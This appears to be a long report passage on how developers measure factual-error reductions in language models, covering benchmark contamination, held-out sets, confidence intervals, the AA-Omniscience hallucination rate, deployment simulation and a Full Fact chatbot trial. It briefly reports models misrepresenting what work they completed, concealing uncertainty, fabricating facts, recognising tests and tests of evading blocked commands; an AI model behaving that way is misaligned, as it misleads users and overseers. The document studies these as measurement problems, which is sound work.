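Researchers have studied contamination mainly in public tests, because anyone can inspect the questions. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, examined GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind, without help from language models, and called the new set GSM1k.

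A lower score on new problems could mean that they are harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

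Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the new problems than on the old ones, and the Phi and Mistral families showed a consistent gap. Models that were more likely to generate the text of the old problems also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems. But the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models may also have seen the old problems, but could do arithmetic well enough not to rely on memory.

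Memorised answers probably help a model more on a factuality test built from flagged conversations than on an arithmetic test. A capable model can calculate how many pages someone writes in a year, but it can't work out an election date it has never encountered.

OpenAI found more serious contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. In each task, a model has to fix a bug, and automated tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

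OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that were not in the task description. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a setting with a particular name, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's later release notes.

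To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. GPT-5 was given the official solution and had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. One model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given away the solution in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced either an official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. The models had therefore been exposed to some of the material, but the test did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

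A developer could run the same check on its own flagged conversations, and the result would be easier to interpret because they are private. A model might have learned a public programming task from any of thousands of web pages, but if it can recite a user's private complaint about Kilimanjaro, that conversation was almost certainly in its training data. Failure to recite it is much weaker evidence that the conversation had no influence, since developers may have used it to train a reward model or to choose between models without the model ever seeing the text.

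Some flagged conversations will have a wrong answer stored as correct, because the user was mistaken and nobody noticed. Another check is whether a new model gives these wrong answers unusually often. If it does, it has probably learned from the stored answers.

Moving to another test does not always solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

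### Held-out and refreshed sets

After its experience with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called for more privately written tests. A flagged-error test set is already private, so other websites can't copy it and competitors can't train on it. But the developer still can, because it holds both the test and the training data. Outsiders have neither, so they can't search the training data for the conversations or question the model about them.

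Zhang and colleagues found a partial solution for their arithmetic test, GSM1k. They kept it private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if several open models reached 95%. They also held back some extra problems in case the companies whose models they tested kept the questions. A developer can't easily promise to publish users' conversations, even with names removed, so outsiders depend on what the developer discloses about its procedures.

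A held-out set is test material kept away from everyone and everything that shapes the model. When splitting flagged conversations to create one, the developer should put all those that contain the same false statement on the same side, rather than split them at random. If 200 conversations contain the same wrong election date, a random split will put about 100 on each side. Training on one half will then fix the errors in the other, and the held-out half will no longer measure generalisation.

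The team that trains the model can freely use one part of the flagged conversations to fix errors. A separate team should keep the other part, test the final model on it once, and record every run. If managers order more training because they dislike the result and then test again, they are using this second part to choose among models, so it is no longer fully held out.

Using newly flagged conversations avoids much of this. Conversations can't have influenced the new model if users flagged them after the developer had finished training it and chosen which version to release. After the announcement, the developer can move these conversations to the repair set and collect new ones for the next release. It then has to rerun the old model on each new set, and still needs flagged conversations from several models to avoid favouring the newest one.

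OpenAI already takes precautions like these in other tests. It waited until GPT-6 Astra's training had ended before building a test of whether the model tries to get around a blocked command. In a test of resistance to jailbreaks, half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added details about which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It could also add a sentence or two on whether the flagged conversations influenced training or model choice, so that readers would know whether the results show repair or generalisation.

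## How many conversations a comparison needs

Chance affects the measured error rate even if the test conversations never influenced training, because a developer tests only some of the conversations that users could have flagged. A different sample would have given a somewhat different rate.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Suppose a model makes a factual error in 40 of 100 conversations. In another 100 from the same source, it might make errors in 36 or 45. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a share p measured on n conversations:

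standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 100, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so here it runs from about 30% to 50%. If the developer repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

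A relative reduction needs its own interval, because it depends on two uncertain rates. The interval is lopsided, since errors can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount. Statisticians therefore use the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is the new error rate divided by the old one. Its standard error is:

√((1 − old rate) ÷ old errors + (1 − new rate) ÷ new errors)

Suppose the new model makes errors in 20 of 100 conversations, compared with the old model's 40:

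1. The risk ratio is 0.5, and its natural logarithm is −0.693.
2. The standard error is √(0.6 ÷ 40 + 0.8 ÷ 20) = 0.235.
3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −1.153 and −0.233.
4. Converting these back gives ratios of 0.32 and 0.79, or cuts of 68% and 21%.

The developer measured a halving, but the true reduction could easily be a quarter or two-thirds. More conversations narrow the interval, though slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many:

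| Conversations per model | Interval if errors fall from 40% to 20% | Interval if errors fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% to 68% cut | Too few errors to calculate |
| 1,000 | 42% to 57% cut | 83% cut to 46% rise |
| 10,000 | 48% to 52% cut | 30% to 64% cut |

A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if the 95% interval excludes "no change". A large reduction can meet this standard even when its size is very uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol's error reductions of roughly 60% as statistically significant. A fall from 20 errors to 8 on 50 conversations per model would also be a significant 60% reduction, but its 95% interval would run from 18% to 81%.

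These formulas become unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true scores and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely if a model makes no errors in 50 conversations, because the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which many statistics programs can calculate. In this example, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

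### Why hard conversations need smaller tests

The power of a test is its chance of finding a significant difference when a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. If each model answers different conversations, the number needed per model is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (old rate × (1 − old rate) + new rate × (1 − new rate)) ÷ (old rate − new rate)²

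For a fall from 40% to 20%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) ÷ 0.04, or about 80 conversations. Other cases need many more:

| Error rate, old → new | Relative reduction | Conversations per model | Old model's expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | 50% | 80 | 32 |
| 10% → 5% | 50% | 430 | 43 |
| 1% → 0.5% | 50% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 40% → 36% | 10% | 2,300 | 920 |
| 1% → 0.9% | 10% | 148,000 | 1,480 |

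To detect a halving of the error rate, a developer needs enough conversations for the old model to make roughly 30 to 50 errors. That could mean 80 hard conversations or 4,700 easy ones. Flagged conversations are therefore attractive, especially if people have to check the answers, because the hard set gives them about a sixtieth as many to check.

Detecting a small improvement takes a large test, even on hard conversations. For GPT-5.3 Instant without web access, OpenAI reported a 9.6% reduction in errors on flagged conversations. If a test with 1,000 conversations per model found a similar reduction, from 40% to 36%, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 20% cut to a 1% rise. A developer could reasonably publish such a result, but only with the interval.

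Small tests also tend to overestimate the improvements they detect. Suppose the true error rate falls from 40% to 32%, a 20% reduction, and the developer tests each model on 100 conversations. The test has only about a 22% chance of giving a significant result. To be significant, the measured gap must be at least about 13 points, a cut of about a third. If the developer announces only significant improvements, every announced figure for a model like this will be far too high.

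Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that the usual statistical standards apply even to difficult tasks once models succeed some of the time. Wang accepts that sample size matters less for a first surprising success, such as solving a famous open problem. The usual standards apply to flagged conversations because models answer many of them correctly.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

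The calculations so far treat the two models' results as independent. In a flagged-error test, both models answer the same prompts, so the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose they answer 200 prompts:

| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 105 | 15 |
| Old model wrong | 35 | 45 |

The old model is wrong on 80 prompts (40%) and the new one on 60 (30%). The new model fixes 35 errors and introduces 15. On the other 150 prompts, both models do equally well, so an unusually easy or hard prompt among them doesn't affect the difference. The standard error of the difference is:

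√(fixed + introduced − (fixed − introduced)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √(50 − 2) ÷ 200 = 3.5 points

The 95% interval for the 10-point fall is therefore 3 to 17 points. If the developer ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the interval 1 to 19. The relative reduction is 25%, and its interval is 8% to 39% with pairing and 2% to 43% without it. To get equally precise results without pairing, the developer would need about 375 prompts for each model.

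McNemar's test checks whether the fixes outnumber the new errors by more than chance would explain. If the models were equally good, each of the 50 changed results would be equally likely to be a fix or a new error. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would then happen about 0.7% of the time.

Pairing helps more when the same questions are difficult for both models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard and found that a typical paired test needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Even so, for 11 of the 40, the leaderboard had too few questions for 80% power to detect a gap of the size displayed. Kotawala also warns that standard sample-size calculators are easy to misuse for paired tests. In one example, three of the five methods examined gave 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028,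 because the user had applied a correction for pairing to a figure meant for one model.

Outsiders usually can't calculate a paired interval because they don't have the results for each prompt. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of the difference is often close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. In the 200-prompt example, both are 3.5 points. A reader who knows one model's error rate and the number of prompts can therefore estimate the margin of error for the difference. Wang's data came from tests whose answers are either right or wrong, such as coding and mathematics, so the approximation may be less accurate for long factual answers.

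Developers should also publish the number of fixes and the number of new errors separately. The same 10-point fall could come from 20 fixes and no new errors, or from 60 fixes and 40 new errors. The interval is 6 to 14 points in the first case and 0.3 to 19.7 points in the second, where a company that had built a product around the old model would also have to look for 40 new problems. If the set consists mostly of the old model's own mistakes, though, the count of new errors will be too low.

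### Many claims from few answers

A developer that grades individual claims can easily have thousands of them, which makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose each model writes 200 answers with 20 claims each, or 4,000 claims. False claims often occur together, so statisticians treat each answer as a cluster and use a correlation to measure how similar its claims are. The correlation is 0 if knowing that one claim is false doesn't help predict whether the answer's other claims are false, and 1 if the claims in each answer are either all true or all false.

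The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

design effect = 1 + (claims per answer − 1) × correlation

With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 4,000 claims therefore carry as much information as about 830 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.2 times the one the simple formula gives.

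Allowing for clustering can change the conclusion. Suppose the share of false claims falls from 10% to 8%, a 20% reduction. If the developer treats all the claims as independent, the interval runs from an 8% reduction to a 30% reduction, so the improvement looks real. With the design effect, it runs from a 41% reduction to a 9% increase. Pairing would narrow both intervals, but the developer would still have to allow for clustering.

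Longer answers add little information. Even if each of the 200 answers contained 1,000 claims, the 200,000 claims together would provide less information than 1,000 independent claims. The developer therefore needs more conversations, and it should publish the number of conversations along with the number of claims.

The size of the correction varies a lot between tests. Miller calculated it for Anthropic models on two reading tests in which several questions share a passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the simple one. On RACE-H, it was only 10% larger.

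The response-level error rate avoids clustering within answers, because each answer counts once. But conversations can also cluster if they share a user or a misconception. On MMLU-Pro, a public test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably, and that number rose to six when Kotawala allowed for clustering by subject.

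Resampling whole conversations is a practical way to handle both pairing and clustering. From a set of 200, a computer draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps both models' answers and all their claims with each conversation. It calculates the relative reduction, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions because different wordings of one question are not independent. If many conversations share a misconception, the computer should draw them as a group. Bowyer and colleagues found that resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests, so it doesn't make up for having too few conversations.

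### Several answers to each prompt

Collecting several answers per prompt averages out the variation in a model's replies but not the variation due to the choice of prompts, so it helps only up to a point. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the model's score by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of answers could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

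Collecting more answers per prompt can help a lot in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between prompts. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. Without pairing or repeated answers, two models that score around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant. Either method alone lowers this to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

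But the developer must not count repeated answers as separate conversations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that this makes the standard error too small. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, researchers ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so in the worst case, 13 runs gave barely more information than one. The researchers concluded that only more tasks would increase the power of their test.

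Lowering a model's randomness setting is a poor substitute for repeated answers. A model that usually gets a question right might then get it right every time, which hides errors that users would see at the normal setting. Miller shows that lowering the setting can also increase the variation between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce.

The variation an interval should include depends on what the developer is claiming. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between accuracy on the questions in a test and accuracy on similar questions. A developer checking whether it has repaired 200 known errors can leave out the variation from choosing prompts, because it only needs to know about those 200. If it announces that a model makes fewer errors in general, it needs to include that variation, which makes the interval wider.

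### Subjects, subgroups and the best result

A set that is large enough for an overall result can be too small for results by subject. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 conversations equally among ten subjects, and the true error rate falls by half, from 40% to 20%, in each. With 100 conversations per subject, chance alone will typically make the measured cut about 65% in the best subject and about 28% in the worst. The developer might then wrongly announce that the model improved most in medicine and least in history.

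A significance test might not prevent this mistake. If errors fell from 40 to 14 in one subject and from 40 to 29 in another, a test comparing only those two subjects would find the difference between them significant at the 5% level. But the developer picked those two out of ten because their results were the most extreme.

Some differences between prompt sets are probably real. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was over 60% lower than the old model's on OpenAI's high-stakes prompts, but only about 30% lower on the other sets. If the old model's error rate was 40% on each set, a gap that large would be statistically significant with about 135 prompts per set.

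The same problem arises whenever a developer calculates many results and reports the best. Three prompt sets, two error rates, and web search on or off give 12 results. If the new model is no better than the old one, each result has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant improvement would be 26%. The true chance is somewhat lower because the results overlap. Choosing the best of many candidate models inflates the chosen model's score in a similar way.

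The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of results, so the threshold for 12 results is 0.42%. If the split of 35 fixes to 15 new errors were one of those 12, its probability of 0.7% would no longer count as significant. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest probability with 5% ÷ 12, the next with 5% ÷ 11, and so on until a probability exceeds its threshold.

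Either correction works only if it covers every comparison the developer made. *evalci* therefore applies its corrections to all pairs of models, including any its user might prefer not to report. Outsiders can't correct for every comparison in a private test, because they don't know how many results the developer left out. The simplest solution is for the developer to choose one main result before running the test, such as the response-level error rate on the flagged set with search on, and to present everything else as secondary.

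### How often researchers and developers report uncertainty

Most papers that introduce tests of language models don't include these calculations. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 such papers from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covered research papers, so the figure doesn't show how often developers report uncertainty in system cards.

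There is less evidence about developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models were tested on versions of the same virology test. Only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but that report left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. Three reports from spring 2025 are too few to describe current practice, and they were unusually detailed for their time.

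*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection, about 100,000 results. It checked for basic details needed to repeat a test, such as the model's settings, but didn't measure how often developers gave error bars. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and test, the outside groups gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none.

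When developers do show error bars, readers can misinterpret them. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, writes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that most AI companies' error bars extend one standard error each way, often without a label. Arawjo bases this claim on charts seen online, not a systematic count. A bar of one standard error each way has only about a 68% chance of containing the true score. For 40 errors in 100 conversations, it would run from 35% to 45%, about half the width of the 95% interval.

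The standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Solomon Messing, which found that standard errors from typical tests of language models were 40% to 60% too small. If the same is true here, the correct confidence intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### Larger samples do not remove bias

A confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for bias from a grader that favours the new model, a test set built from the old model's mistakes, or test conversations that influenced training. Adding more conversations narrows the interval but doesn't reduce these biases.

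Suppose two models are equally accurate, but the way the developer chose the conversations makes the error rate appear to fall from 40% to 32%. With 100 conversations per model, the 95% confidence interval for the relative change runs from a 45% cut to a 16% rise, which includes the true value, no change. With 10,000 per model, it runs from a 23% cut to a 17% cut, so the larger test would convince more people of an improvement that didn't happen.

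Bias can matter more than chance in a large test such as SimpleQA. The test has 4,326 questions, so the margin of error for a model that scores 40% is only about 1.5 points, but the roughly 3% of questions that are faulty could change the score by more than that. For most of the questions, OpenAI also required that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had given a false answer. This puts those two models at a disadvantage against newer ones, and adding more questions chosen the same way would not remove that disadvantage.

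Bean and colleagues argue that a smaller, well-chosen test can be more informative than a larger one. For a developer that already has several thousand flagged conversations, auditing the grader or collecting flagged conversations from other models is probably a better use of money than adding thousands more of the same kind.

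## Checking the results against other evidence

In spring 2026, two measurements of GPT-5.5 seemed to contradict each other. OpenAI had reported progress on flagged conversations from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and again from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. But the news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on *AA-Omniscience*, an independent test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, at 57%.

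### What the 86% measures

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe how the test works. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models can't search the web, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then sorts the answers into four groups. One question concerns the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is:

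hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so a rate of 86% does not mean that 86% of GPT-5.5's answers were false. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 scored 20 on the index, so with 57% right it must have been wrong on 37%. That leaves 6% that it declined or got partly right, and 37 ÷ 43 is 86%. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for the other two models:

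| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |

The criticism of GPT-5.5 was still fair. Gemini answered nearly as many questions correctly and gave far fewer wrong answers, because it more often declined questions it couldn't answer correctly.

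But the hallucination rate can rise while the number of errors falls. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, GPT-5 was right on 39% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49%. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate five points higher but was wrong on only 37% of the questions, a quarter fewer. It got many more questions right and gave wrong answers to nearly all of the rest. The comparison is approximate, because GPT-5.5 ran at a higher reasoning effort and Artificial Analysis may have changed some questions in between.

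OpenAI's results and the 86% can therefore both be correct. The two tests also differ in ways unrelated to the formula. ChatGPT can look up the heat content of coal coke, while a model taking this test has to remember it. A model that replies "probably 28.0, but check a table" has still given an answer, so the grader would probably mark it incorrect, although the warning would help a real user. The questions are also harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, since Jackson and colleagues expect only an expert to be able to answer them.

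The 86% figure is most relevant to someone who builds a product on GPT-5.5 without web search and needs the model to decline questions it can't answer. For someone who uses ChatGPT with search, OpenAI's test on flagged conversations is closer to real use, though the test is private.

AA-Omniscience should not be biased much against any one older model, which gives it a clear advantage over the flagged set for comparing versions. Artificial Analysis tried each candidate question on models from many companies before deciding whether it was hard enough, whereas OpenAI's flagged set consists of conversations in which its own earlier models failed.

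The index has its own weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at launch.

### Later models on the same test

Artificial Analysis has tested several successive OpenAI models, so its results can serve as a rough check on OpenAI's own. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the hallucination rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

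| Old model → new model | OpenAI's flagged conversations | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | "Slightly fewer" errors | 86% → 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | "Substantially fewer" errors | 92% → 51% |

Both sources indicate that GPT-6 Astra makes fewer factual errors. Its accuracy was four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and its hallucination rate was lower, so it didn't avoid errors just by declining questions that Sol would have got right. If Sol answered 50% to 60% of the questions correctly, Astra gave about half as many wrong answers. This is the best outside support for any of OpenAI's recent claims about factual errors. The test didn't use web search, and OpenAI's earlier gains had been smaller without it.

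The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are less encouraging. Sol would have had to get more than about 60% of the questions right to give fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.5. The comparison is again imperfect, because Sol ran at the "max" reasoning setting and GPT-5.5 at "xhigh".

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore guess more than GPT-6 Astra did, but the test had changed in October. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' index scores. This should affect the hallucination rate less than the accuracy, because the rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly. Only testing both Astra models on the new version would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra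 guesses more.

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second for accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 also leads Artificial Analysis' broader ranking of 74 models, with a score of 65, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. But a model's overall ranking is a poor guide to how often it guesses. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that some models with strong overall scores had high hallucination rates, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did better on the factual index than many more capable models.

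An earlier Fable release looks better if judged only by accuracy and much worse if judged only by hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of the questions, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, and its index score was the same as Fable 5's.

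These scores may also partly reflect an older model's answers, because Anthropic sends it some of the questions that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its wider set of tests, mostly on science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience.

Google's models now guess least often. On the October version, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Carbon's index score of 54 implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and about 22% incorrectly. Carbon is the better choice of the two if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one.

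AA-Omniscience can't detect every way an answer gets worse. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a separate test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts. A count of factual errors wouldn't show this decline either.

### Replaying ordinary conversations

OpenAI's replays of ordinary ChatGPT conversations avoid the main bias of the flagged set. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this method deployment simulation. The new model writes answers to replace the old model's, and a judge model labels them. OpenAI counts particular faults to forecast how often each will occur in ordinary use, then compares the forecast with how often they occur in real conversations after release.

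The new model seems unable to tell that simulated conversations are tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, but it recognised nearly all of the material in some traditional tests. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, criticises most safety tests for being recognisable and unrepresentative. Flagged conversations should be hard to recognise as tests because real users wrote them, but they probably aren't representative.

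OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it recorded its forecasts for 20 kinds of fault before release, so it couldn't adjust them afterwards. Across all the models it studied, the median error was a factor of 1.5, though some errors were much larger. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

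A forecast that could be off by a factor of 1.5 can't reliably detect a change of about 30%. Suppose OpenAI observes a fault in 10 of every 1,000 real answers from the old model and forecasts 7 for the new one. If the forecast is too low by a factor of 1.5, the true rate is 10.5 and the new model is no better. OpenAI therefore also replays the same conversations with the old model and compares the two simulations. If the replay inflates both rates by a factor of 1.5, they become 15 and 10.5, which is still a 30% fall. The comparison goes wrong only if the replay distorts one model's results more than the other's.

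In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used this approach to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5. Cases where the model concealed its uncertainty fell by 10%, and cases where it misrepresented what work it had completed fell by about 30%. Fabricated facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI does not list this change as significant, so it may be due to chance.

Even those two falls are weaker evidence than they seem, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of faults it examined. With 20 faults and no real change in any of them, about two would appear significant by chance.

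The simulation and the flagged-error test also count different things. The simulation's judge looks for misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations by examining the reasoning that the model writes before answering. This can reveal a claim that the reasoning shows was made up, but not a false claim that the reasoning treats as true. The flagged-error test should catch both, because its grader checks the answer against the web.

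GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations, but selection alone could explain that difference. Sol may have fabricated facts slightly more often than GPT-5.5 in ordinary conversations, and it had a higher hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. None of these results is decisive, but together they give little reason to believe that the July version of Sol was more accurate than GPT-5.5.

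### Simulating deployment to count factual errors

OpenAI could use deployment simulation to estimate how often its models make factual errors in ordinary use. Factual errors are far more common than the rarest faults the method can measure, which occur in about one in 200,000 messages. If 6% of the old model's answers contain an error, as with GPT-5.2 on representative prompts, and the new model's true rate is 4.2%, about 2,300 conversations per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has already replayed 1.3 million conversations.

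Grading ordinary conversations would be harder than sampling them. Errors are rarer there than in flagged conversations, so false alarms would distort the result more, and people would have to check a large sample of the grader's decisions.

Another difficulty is web search, which OpenAI gives as an example of a tool that is hard to replay because the web keeps changing. Even if both models run at the same time, corrections published since the original conversations may make their error rates lower than those users experienced.

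The most valuable part of the method may be the forecast. A developer that announces 30% fewer factual errors could also publish the error rate it expects in real conversations, then measure that rate a month after launch. The measurement would still depend on the developer's own grader, but choosing a flattering figure would be much harder.

The developer would need to keep the method stable long enough to make the check. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't fairly validate its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to prioritize such checks for future cards.

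Researchers outside OpenAI can run a simpler version of its study. When OpenAI replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own data. The WildChat forecasts were often within a factor of three of the true rate, and they were right about which of two models was better more often than chance.

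A university group could run an old and a new model on the same WildChat conversations and check the facts with its own grader. This check would be too imprecise to verify a 30% reduction in errors, but it could show that a claimed 50% reduction had not happened. The main drawback is that developers can also download WildChat, so a new model may have been trained on it.

### An independent trial with fact-checkers

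In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began testing chatbots on claims that its reporters were investigating. Before publishing each article, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, then asked it again after publication. In the first five months, the reporters found 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and videos. For instance, several models accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

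Professional fact-checkers had already researched each answer in the trial, which is an advantage over automated tests. But Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. The questions were also much harder than typical ones because they were about false or misleading claims circulating online.

The total also hides how many models were wrong, because Full Fact counted an error once even if four models made it. Its list names the models responsible. For the 33 errors found before publication, they add up to:

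| Model | Errors it made or shared |
|---|---|
| Grok | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 |

Full Fact's list allows a rough comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Full Fact did not set out to compare successive versions. The newer model made 30% fewer of these errors. Both models made three of the errors, the older model alone made another seven, and the newer model alone made another four. Assuming that Full Fact put every question to both, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur 55% of the time if the models were equally good. The 30% difference is therefore almost no evidence that the newer model makes fewer errors.

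In the second round of questions, Grok and one Gemini model stopped accepting a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after finding Full Fact's articles. Two other Gemini models still accepted it. If a developer had included this question in a flagged-error test, the models that found the articles would have scored higher without becoming any better at recognising fake images.

Grok also gave an example of why avoiding a known error isn't enough. Its first answer included an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When asked again after the article appeared, it left out the quotation but falsely claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. A flagged-error test would count the second answer as a success by the reproduction rate but a failure by the response-level error rate.

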